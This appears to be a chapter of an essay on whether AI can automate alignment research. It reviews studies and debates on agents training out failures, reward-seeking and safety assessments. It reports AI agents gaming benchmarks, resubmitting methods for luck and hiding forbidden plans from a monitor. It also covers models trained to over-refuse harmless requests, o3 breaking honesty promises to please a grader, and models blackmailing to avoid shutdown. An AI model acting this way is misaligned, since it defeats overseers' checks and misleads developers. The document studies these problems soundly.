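Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents a broader task and a test that was harder to game. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating, under pressure, something the model knows to be false) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page the model is processing). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open-weight model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

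Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed what share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, much as PGR does. It then took the *geometric mean* of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent gained nothing from a method that made no progress on one benchmark.

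Several rules dealt with the earlier shortcuts. The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. A separate AI monitor read each method's code before it ran and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. For each failure, the researchers also kept one benchmark completely hidden from the agents.

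Finally, they ran a behavioural audit with a tool called Petri. An AI auditor invents a new scenario, talks to the trained model, and tries to provoke the failure. An AI judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10.

Anthropic reports that the agents' methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods did better in almost all the audits and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

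For two of the failures, the researchers audited methods from different points in the rankings to see how closely the benchmark scores tracked the audit results. Lower ratings are safer.

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
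| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all the benefit of the top ones, and for deception the top method was no better than a middling one. Goodhart's law would predict something like this. But Chen and colleagues point out that the small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn, or that the gains may have continued too slowly to detect with four methods per failure.

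### One benchmark at a time

The researchers also gave one team of agents a weaker test, a single prompt-injection benchmark to optimise instead of three. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on one of the other two. On the remaining benchmark the gap grew by 11.9%, so the model did worse than before training.

They repeated this with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each of three eight-agent teams optimised a different benchmark. All three teams raised their scores on their own benchmarks, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not optimised was close to zero.

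The jailbreak experiment also had an obvious loophole, because a model that refuses everything never helps with a harmful request. The researchers checked for over-refusal. On one benchmark, methods that failed this check had closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. In the worst case, the trained model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the check, the agents would have scored best by making the model refuse too many harmless requests.

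### Ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each person had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers received $150.

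The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. The geometric mean puts a single attempt at a disadvantage, because the whole score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

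For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' result and resembled their best method, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a plain question. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything.

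In 30 new runs, the researchers also gave the agents a human idea to start from. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

### Side effects and cheating

The capability checks missed some damage. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of the failures they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The check used only 200 prompts, so it could not distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from noise. Chen and colleagues say that it rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. Any one drop could be chance, but if falls and rises were equally likely and the results independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results are not fully independent, since some failures share a model, but a small real loss of capability is still much more likely than chance.

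A monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, much like the agents that had picked random winners in the earlier study. Ten used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight had descriptions that hid a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some methods did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its ranking, and none became a reported result.

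The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was the same model as the agents, Opus 4.8, and relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal attempts to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning might not.

### A trial on an early Opus 4.8

Most of the study used strong agents to improve much weaker models. In one trial, however, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could only create training data. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best, which used about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored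 72%.

The two figures are less comparable than they look. The agent optimised for the same Petri audit that produced the final score, so the 65%, unlike the small-model results, was not checked with a separate test. Anthropic's training also has to cover much more than these ten failures. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a production model would normally undergo.

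### How much of the research people did

In both studies people decided what counted as success, and the agents looked for ways to achieve it.

| Work done by people | Weak-to-strong study | Ten-failure study |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | One problem with an objective score | Ten failures that public benchmarks could measure |
| Building the test | Three datasets, each with two kinds of test questions, and the removal of clues | Three to five benchmarks per failure, plus a hidden one |
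| Setting limits | Patches against new shortcuts | Bans on benchmark data and stronger teachers, capability checks, a fixed training time |
| Planning further checks | Two other tasks and a production model | Audits, larger models and a search for cheating |

Neither study reports how many hours this took, but part of it can be estimated. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its examples and 25 responses from a model to confirm that the labels were right and that the questions provoked the failure. They covered ten failures with at least four benchmarks each, which comes to about 2,000 items, or 33 hours at a minute per item. This estimate excludes the time spent on benchmarks they rejected and the work of the many other researchers who built the benchmarks.

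Even the instructions to the agents needed care. An earlier version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, includes part of the briefing on hallucination (claims by a model that its source does not support). The briefing tells the agents to produce a model that asserts only what the source supports but stays useful, and warns that refusing, hedging or rejecting every claim won't raise the score. It also gives a hint for each benchmark.

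For the larger models, which were scored by the audit instead of the benchmarks, the researchers had to add further conditions. They added a test for coherent text because a model that produces gibberish gets a good safety rating, since the judge finds nothing to object to. They also rejected methods that made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested.

The agents devised and ran nearly all the experiments, but two of the study's results suggest that the benchmarks people supplied mattered more than their research ideas. The agents did no better with human research ideas than without them. When the researchers removed all but one benchmark, equally capable agents produced methods that failed on almost all the others.

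So people still did W, and the value of the results depended on it. Delegation still saved labour, because public benchmarks already supplied much of W and a single set of them could score 150 methods. The saving is smaller for a failure that nobody has measured yet. Chen and colleagues name new and rare failures as a problem for their approach, and suggest that AI might help by turning a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation. People would still have to recognise the first examples as failures.

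### Learning what the grader wants

The agents' shortcuts raise the question of whether training teaches models to pursue high scores from the grader, the program or model that evaluates their work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that pursues high scores behaves the same way as one that pursues the developers' goal.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, which claimed, for instance, that the grader rewards one way of writing a list in Python while users prefer another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes lists the way it believes the grader likes,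 the model is *reward-seeking*. They measure this by comparing how often the two copies use a given style. They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks it correctly identified which of these each model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

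| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Late in training, whether the model was honest depended mostly on what it predicted would score well. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to favor the grader's preferences more over those of users and developers, though the strength of this trend varied by evaluation. The researchers also compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with versions of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferences was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the versions trained to cheat.

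Released models also go through safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that people used. Reinforcement learning may also have this effect only in some models or with some kinds of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it.

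Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits become more or less common during such training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind has at most 100 chances to earn a reward, while working out what the grader rewards can help on all 10,000 attempts. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the broad training that makes an agent useful for research also makes it more likely to look for the kind of shortcuts Wen and colleagues found.

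Reward-seeking could also undermine the fixes that such agents produce. Training a model against an alignment benchmark may teach it to be honest or may only teach it that such graders reward honesty, and its score would rise either way. In the Opus 4.8 trial, the researchers guarded against this by rejecting methods that made the model show more signs of recognising a test, but the judge looked for those signs in what the model wrote. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Opus 4.8's internal activity showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

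## Asking an AI to solve a problem its users do not understand

The agents that raised alignment scores worked on problems that people already knew how to measure. Some researchers hope to go much further and have AI work out how to keep control of a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any person. Nobody knows how to do that, and nobody can write down a reliable test of whether a proposal would work, so the client needs help with W as well as the answer.

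### A minimum viable product

Jan Leike proposed such a plan in a 2022 essay. In a start-up, a "minimum viable product" is the simplest version of a product that customers can use. Leike's equivalent is an AI just good enough at alignment research, and just trustworthy enough, to help develop better alignment techniques. Those techniques would make it safer to build a stronger AI, which could do more of the research.

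*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) lists automated alignment research as one of three parts of OpenAI's strategy, alongside training models on human feedback and using AI to help people evaluate models. The following year, OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever with four years to solve the alignment problem. The podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher at about human level and then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

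The plan is appealing partly because its target is modest. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), a safe superintelligence would also be a safe alignment researcher, so building the researcher can't be harder than building the superintelligence. And if people could align a superintelligence on their own, they could also do it with a good assistant. The plan can therefore succeed whenever unaided human research could, and perhaps in some cases where it couldn't. But this argument doesn't explain how people would know that they had built a good assistant.

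Leike relied on evaluation being easier than generation. In the online discussion of his proposal, he separated two versions of this claim. The strong version is that people can judge alignment proposals well enough never to accept a bad one. They could reject many good ones, since a computer can always produce more. (In the earlier formula, t can be low as long as f is close to zero.) If this were true, developers could simply train an AI on people's verdicts, but Leike thought the strong version was unlikely. The weaker version is that people with AI assistance are better at judging proposals than at producing them, and he was fairly optimistic that this would be enough.

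Paul Christiano supported the plan with reservations. He commented that getting help from weak AI systems accounted for a significant part of his optimism about alignment, and might make his own research irrelevant in the long run. But he saw several ways to fail:

- AI systems might be worse at alignment than at causing trouble, and become dangerous before they became useful.
- Some research might have to happen in sequence, so a sudden supply of AI labour couldn't make up for missing groundwork.
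- People might be unable to oversee the work because they couldn't tell what counted as progress.
- The problem might have no solution, in which case people would want to know early enough to avoid building dangerous kinds of AI.

These are all reasons for people to keep doing alignment research themselves, partly because skilled researchers know what to look for in an AI's work. Christiano concluded that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research by hand. He thought there was a roughly even chance that AI would surpass people at advancing AI before it surpassed them at advancing alignment.

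John Wentworth was less hopeful, arguing in the same discussion that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. Christiano replied that the size of this danger depends on the subject, and that alignment falls somewhere between mathematics, where checking is much easier than producing, and subjects that rest on complicated judgements. Wentworth thought that subjects differ because evaluation is easy where people have robust definitions of what they are studying, as in much of physics, and that alignment doesn't have such definitions yet. Christiano answered that recognising a robust definition is still easier than inventing one. Claude Shannon's 1948 definition of information, for instance, was far easier to appreciate than to devise.

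### Seven perpendicular lines

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) develops the objection from the comedy video *The Expert*. A client asks an engineer for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The engineer tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that the task is possible in principle.

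On a flat sheet, any line perpendicular to a horizontal one is vertical, so no third line can be perpendicular to both. Three mutually perpendicular lines fit in ordinary space, and seven would need seven dimensions. The client lacks the little geometry needed to see that the request makes no sense, so she can't tell whether the engineer is being honest or just unhelpful.

In the best case, the engineer ignores the incoherent parts of the request, works out what the client needs and delivers that. But he may guess wrong about what she wants, or each may wrongly believe the other has understood. Or he may give her something that looks right and hide its flaws, which Wentworth suspects is a profitable strategy for experts. An AI might not even object to the request, since some language models given impossible coding tasks cheated the tests or reported success.

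The video is optimistic in one respect, because the client already has a competent and honest engineer. Someone who knows nothing about a subject is at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to ignore problems. Wentworth quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who blamed ugly American cars on companies run by people with bad taste. Executives without taste can't recognise a good designer from a portfolio or rely on awards, which mostly follow fashion and connections.

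Developers make a similar choice when they train an AI, because they decide which answers to reward. If they can't tell expert reasoning about alignment from confident nonsense, they will reward some of each.

Wentworth finally argues that the client may never find out anything went wrong. He imagines someone asking a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it proposed. The model has learned only to predict text, so it produces whatever would usually follow such a question on the internet. A colleague examines the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss decides to trust the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good.

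This example dates from the time of GPT-3. Developers now train models to answer questions, so this exact mistake is less likely. Even then, Wentworth expected at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot it, and he expected real failures to be subtler. But the example shows how an accurate check can mislead people who don't know which faults to check for, because the colleague looked for deception and found none, and nobody thought to look for anything else.

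Engineers usually see what goes wrong and fix it. The ST5 team could redesign their antenna because they knew the new orbit needed a signal at angles where the old design was weak. The boss in Wentworth's example doesn't know that the answer is worthless, so more attempts won't help.

Wentworth considers better user interfaces as a partial remedy. He retells a story about an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever was identical to the flap lever. The designers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But the designer of an interface for alignment research must already know which mistakes its users will make, which also requires expertise.

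He would prefer that the client learn the subject. Partial knowledge helps, because a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to notice the mistake. Wentworth adds that the client needs to understand the hard part of the problem, aligning systems much smarter than people, rather than tricks that work only on weaker systems. In the cost formula, a client would have to do some of the work in P to be able to do W.

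### Understanding an idea and inventing it

In a review of Wentworth's essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy accepted many of these dangers but thought he had neglected the main reason for hope, which is that people find it easier to understand an idea than to invent it. Even a client with limited expertise can therefore get some value from an expert. If this were mostly false, she argued, marketplaces of ideas wouldn't work at all. She thinks someone who had really solved alignment would find it easier to convince people than someone with a wrong solution would.

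She is surely right that understanding an idea is easier than developing it. Students learn calculus in a year or two, though mathematicians took generations to develop it. But a student who can follow a correct proof may also accept a subtly wrong one. The share of accepted work that is good depends on t/f, and making good ideas easier to understand mainly raises t. Kosoy's point about marketplaces is better evidence that f can be low, since people have often come to accept true ideas over persuasive false ones. In the sciences, however, this often required experiments and sometimes took decades.

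Kosoy had doubts too. Developers could train an AI to explain its ideas as usefully as possible, but they could test it only on subjects they understand, and its explanations might be less reliable on alignment. She also imagined a reckless company asking its own AI about alignment and following the reckless plan the AI suggested. She thought delegation might still help a cautious developer who moved one step at a time, reflected at length on each proposal and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knew how to build.

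### Whether human research would fail too

Another reply to Wentworth is that his argument proves too much. If people can't recognise a solution to alignment, human researchers can't solve it either, since they also have to judge proposals. One participant in the 2022 discussion added that people would then struggle to convince anyone to adopt a good proposal, even one written by a person. A commenter on Wentworth's 2023 essay concluded more generally that if people can't outsource a piece of alignment research to an AI, they can't do it themselves either.

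Wentworth answered that people who can't judge a solution today may learn to do so by working on the problem, and will then be able to delegate more of it. The commenter suggested that an AI could also propose ways to verify solutions, and people could check those methods. Wentworth compared this to the client in the video hiring someone to devise a method for checking lines. She would then have to judge the method, and he thought she would do better to draw some lines on paper.

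The argument also assumes that reviewers are equally good at judging human and AI proposals. Several people in the 2022 discussion doubted this. A person writing a proposal may make mistakes but is usually trying to be right, whereas an AI under strong optimisation pressure may have learned to produce whatever reviewers accept.

Suppose that one proposal in five is good, whoever writes it, and that reviewers accept 80% of the good ones. They accept 10% of the bad proposals that people write, but 40% of the bad ones from an AI trained to win their approval. The odds that an accepted proposal is good are then

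- human proposals: 1/4 × 80/10 = 2, so two thirds of those accepted are good;
- AI proposals: 1/4 × 80/40 = 1/2, so one third of those accepted are good.

To match the human share with the same reviewers, the AI would have to write good proposals half the time instead of a fifth of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show how human research could succeed where delegation fails. An AI could also do better than people if it produced good proposals often enough.

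Developers might avoid the higher f by training an AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for reviewers' approval. One participant thought imitation alone could speed up the field substantially. An imitator would probably make similar mistakes to the researchers it learned from, which reviewers have some practice at catching. Imitation might help less with problems those researchers don't know how to approach.

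### Judging the work or the process behind it

Carlsmith explains the difference between human and AI proposals by separating two kinds of evaluation. If some professors wrote a textbook on string theory, readers could check the book itself, which he calls *output-focused* evaluation, or ask who wrote it and how, which he calls *process-focused* evaluation. He points out that people usually combine the two. Researchers generally have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good work, but less evidence that an AI is, so with an AI they have to rely more on evaluating the research itself.

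*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, usually with AI assistance. For example, people might split a hard evaluation into smaller parts, or listen to two AI systems argue about it. Carlsmith doubts that such methods would let a large team of average online workers judge new research in string theory. But Leike's plan starts with an AI about as good as the best human researchers, so the gap between the evaluator and the generator should be much smaller.

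Developers can evaluate the process by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. They might train the model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones, then use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems too hard for them to mark. They can also examine the model's internal workings. Either method could fail if the model deliberately misled them.

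A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that the physics method can fail without deliberate deception. A model may learn to produce good alignment research, or research that looks good to people. Either model would do well on problems that people can grade. They would differ only on the hardest problems, where nobody could detect the difference.

### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith also divides research according to how people can judge it.

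| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | A score | Improving weak-to-strong supervision |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics, with judgement about what they mean | Testing whether an oversight method works |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out how future AI systems could become dangerous |

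Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in conceptual subjects such as philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some political debates. Experts in those subjects still disagree about basic questions after long arguments. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on the tools available for judging it, regardless of how hard the thinking was. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

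Research that begins as theory can also become testable, as ideas about deceptive AI and scalable oversight did when models improved. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require some conceptual work that nobody can test in time. He is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level alignment researcher won't require any major advances of that kind. Even then, someone has to combine many different results into an estimate of whether the AI is safe, which he accepts is partly a conceptual task.

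He argues for starting with the empirical work because it would help with the rest. An AI that did good empirical research could run a huge number of experiments on oversight methods. It could also study how training on one task affects behaviour on another, and develop better tools for examining a model's internal workings. People could check this research much as they check other science. They could then use the best methods to judge conceptual work, or to decide how far to trust the AI that produced it.

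The last step is the least certain, because researchers normally test an evaluation method on questions with known answers, and philosophy has few of those. One commenter asked how a better understanding of models would help anyone decide whether an untestable idea is a good contribution. Carlsmith acknowledges that experiments are harder in such subjects and that nobody knows how far scalable oversight will go. His argument is a good reason to begin with empirical work, but conceptual work might still be hard to judge afterwards.

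Steven Byrnes, another commenter, thought the three categories distracted from the simpler difference between progress that is easy to verify and progress that is hard to verify. In the sciences, he wrote, people with good judgement can often work out an answer from indirect evidence, then gather more direct evidence until everyone else has to agree, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas survive, and the people who hold them can rise to senior positions and hire others who agree. If Byrnes is right, a field without good tests may also lose the ability to choose people who can judge its work well.

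### The answer "nothing is missing"

Wentworth objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking too. In a comment collected in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, he gives the example of looking up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they use as signals. He found figures of about one and about ten milliseconds. The shorter one seemed to come from experiments that measured how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between two cells. The experimenters had assumed that it clears mainly through reabsorption.

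Repeating the experiments would produce the same two figures. Wentworth thinks that the assumption is wrong and that finding the error required someone to ask whether the experiments measured what the researchers thought they measured.

Carlsmith agreed that science needs this kind of thinking, but replied that his category depends on how people can evaluate a claim. If an AI suggested that the chemical leaves the gap before the cells reabsorb it, scientists could probably test that.

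Wentworth replied that if he asks an AI whether an analysis is missing an important idea and it names one, he can usually check the suggestion, but he can't check an answer that nothing is missing. He said that language models already sometimes failed to mention a serious confusion in a theory he had shown them.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested that an AI might become thorough with enough training in raising useful considerations. He also offered two lower standards. The AI could mention the considerations it clearly knows about, or be not much worse than human researchers at finding important ones. Wentworth answered that "hope" was a good word for plans that rely on an assumption nobody can verify. He added that heavy reinforcement learning already led models to game their rewards.

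Researchers could test part of Greenblatt's comparison of AI with people by removing a known idea from each of a hundred papers and counting how often the AI and a group of experts notice that it is missing. This would give an estimate of how often the AI misses ideas that somebody has already had. It would be much weaker evidence about ideas that are new to everyone, which a solution to alignment may need.

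Carlsmith's main answer was that other fields face the same problem. A company can ask an AI for designs that make training more efficient and measure whether each one works, but it can't tell how many better designs the AI failed to suggest. He was looking for a reason alignment would be harder to automate than other research, and didn't think Wentworth had given one. Wentworth roughly agreed, and also expected companies to want AI that is good at conceptual work, because ordinary science needs it.

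Missing an idea can have very different consequences. If an AI overlooks a more efficient design, the company spends more than it had to, but if it overlooks a flaw in the case for running a powerful system, people may run a dangerous one. Carlsmith notes in the essay that evaluation failures in other fields may have lower stakes.

### Revenue as a test

Another commenter gave a reason of the kind Carlsmith was looking for. Companies can ultimately judge research into AI's capabilities by objective measures such as revenue, and later perhaps by the world's production of chips and electricity, but for alignment they have only human judgement, which may be wrong. They can also try again after a failed attempt to make AI more capable, but perhaps not after a failure of alignment. The commenter thought capabilities research might therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people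 work on automating alignment. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible and was one reason to slow down the development of more capable systems.

Carlsmith was also somewhat reassured by economic incentives. Companies want AI to do many kinds of work that are hard to evaluate, so they should be willing to pay for better evaluation methods, which alignment researchers could use too. A thought experiment in a further comment cast doubt on this. Someone gives an AI $100,000 and promises to press its reward button if they can later withdraw $1 billion. They will wait a year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for fraud. They don't need to know how to judge a business plan, because they can rely mostly on the money and the year of checking.

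A lot of work can be judged by its results. A website that doesn't work loses customers, and a bad head of marketing fails to attract them. The commenter gave a bridge as an exception, because a bad design can fail catastrophically long after the client accepts it. If alignment is more like designing a bridge than a website, businesses may automate most of their work by waiting for results, without ever developing the evaluation methods that alignment research needs.

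The thought experiment assumes that the AI can already carry out a long and difficult project and will work for a delayed reward. When results take too long to arrive or are too rare to train on, companies would still need better ways to judge work in progress. The reassurance Carlsmith draws from the thought experiment therefore depends on how much valuable work has either problem.

### Making alignment research measurable

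Leike now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he says he is more optimistic than ever. He had been nervous in early 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and lying. Later that year, new Claude models did much better in automated audits like those in the ten-failure study. In Anthropic's tests, training aimed at one kind of failure, such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, reduced it to about zero. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

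He also writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. Once they can't, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test they can't see and don't fully trust.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if it has clear evaluation criteria on which experts reliably agree. A task is *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria, and *hard to supervise* if human judgement about it is also systematically flawed. Leike concedes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research focused on them for much of 2025. His team doesn't really know why. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods have little to improve.

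This complicates his plan, because he counts alignment research as a hard fuzzy task. But he argues that researchers can make much of it measurable. PGR already measures progress in weak-to-strong supervision, and audits measure how well developers have aligned the models they release. AI attackers can test safeguards meant to limit harm from a misbehaving model. In other areas, researchers could write a scoring guide, let an AI optimise for it, and revise it until it is hard to game. The 2026 experiments with AI agents support his argument where a good score exists, though people had to build the tests.

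Some decisions would still need *research taste*, a sense of which experiments are worth doing. Leike suggests having AI try many experiments, then filtering the findings and replicating the most interesting ones several times. He says decisions based on taste take up only a very small part of his team's time.

Suppose such decisions take one of every 20 hours of research. If AI did the other 19 hours of work, the same people could direct 20 times as much research. If they also had to spend an hour checking the AI's work, they could direct only ten times as much. Delegation could therefore be worth a great deal even if AI never acquired good taste, but the gain depends on whether an hour of checking is enough.

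A reply beneath the essay gives a reason to doubt that it would be. Its writer shared Leike's optimism about the near future, but argued that all research involves fuzzy judgement that can't be separated out for people to check. An AI that writes the code for an experiment also decides how to organise it, what to plot and which patterns to mention. Even a task that looks well defined involves dozens of these choices. If most researchers use the same model or closely related ones, they may also share its mistakes, a problem that Bowkis and colleagues examine in safety assessments.

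Leike's proposal to repeat interesting results would catch some errors, particularly results that arose by chance, but not a poor choice that the AI makes every time. An AI that repeated the nerve-cell experiment would keep finding about one millisecond and grow more confident in a figure that rests on a false assumption.

The reply also predicts that AI judgement will get worse as research moves beyond what people have done. Models have learned from many human examples what a clear graph or a readable explanation looks like. There are fewer examples of good judgement about research that no person could do, so training would depend more on people's preferences between outputs. The reply offers no measurements to support this prediction, and better training methods might prevent the decline. But the decline would affect the kind of work on which Leike's team has made the least progress.

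### Gaming the new scores

In the 2022 discussion, Christiano described the usual worry about optimising for a reward, which is that an AI may find it easier to hijack the reward than to do a hard task. He thought this worry was only loosely related to how well people can judge alignment research.

Leike's 2026 approach brings the two closer together. Turning a fuzzy task into a measurable one gives researchers a score to improve, but the model can game that score. Later versions of o3 increasingly acted on predictions of what their grader would reward, which suggests that the danger is real.

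Leike would presumably revise the test whenever a model games it, as researchers did when agents exploited the weak-to-strong scoring service. The researchers understood that task well enough to see that the agents were recovering labels instead of training a better student. If a model proposed a way to control an AI smarter than they are, they might not understand the proposal well enough to notice that the model had gamed the test.

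## Asking an AI whether a new model is safe

The most important question about a newly trained AI model is how likely it is to be safe. The question fits in one sentence, so W is close to zero, at least nominally. But a developer who asks an AI this question can't directly check the answer. The ST5 team could put their antenna in a test chamber, but nobody can give a powerful AI real chances to cause a disaster and watch what it does before deciding whether to release it.

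Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, call the answer an *overall safety assessment*. They narrow "safe" to "not scheming", where a scheming model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The assessment is an estimate, from all the available evidence, of the probability that the new model is not scheming. It should also be *calibrated*, meaning that about 99 in 100 of the models rated 99% likely to be safe are in fact safe.

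In one plan, much like Leike's, people first confirm that an AI agent is not scheming. That agent helps them assess its successor, the successor helps them assess the next model, and people do less of the work each time. Mistakes can build up along the chain. If each assessment has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the first 20 are all right is only about 82%.

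The plan might fail visibly because nobody finds a way to align the next model. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned that the research will look convincing but the assessment will be wrong, even though no agent tried to deceive anyone.

Companies already write such assessments, though people still do most of the judging. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight claims that the risk is "low". It answers a narrower question than most people would ask. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section covers harm an AI causes on purpose and leaves out sloppy code and honest mistakes, which can also do serious damage.

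### From test results to behaviour

Since researchers can't observe the behaviour they care about, they measure proxies for it. They test whether the model is honest, examine its internal activity, and experiment on weaker models trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the new model.

Suppose the model is honest in 990 of 1,000 test conversations. If it could tell that these were tests, the result may be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it couldn't, the result's value still depends on whether the conversations resemble the situations in which dishonesty would do the most harm. More conversations of the same kind would make the 99% estimate more precise but wouldn't resolve either problem. The results also can't settle how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. Anthropic argues that this awareness only partly undermines its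 assessment of its models, while Mowshowitz thinks it would undermine the assessment much more if the model were in fact dangerous.

Even alignment tasks that look well defined require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues describe, for example, an agent that probes a model for bad behaviour. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build a scenario, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. A reviewer who reads only the results may not notice those decisions.

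### Ten favourable studies

Even when every study is sound, someone has to combine them. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, then receives ten favourable studies. Each favourable result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe, so the odds rise from 1:1 to 2¹⁰:1, or 1,024:1. The chance that the model is unsafe falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%.

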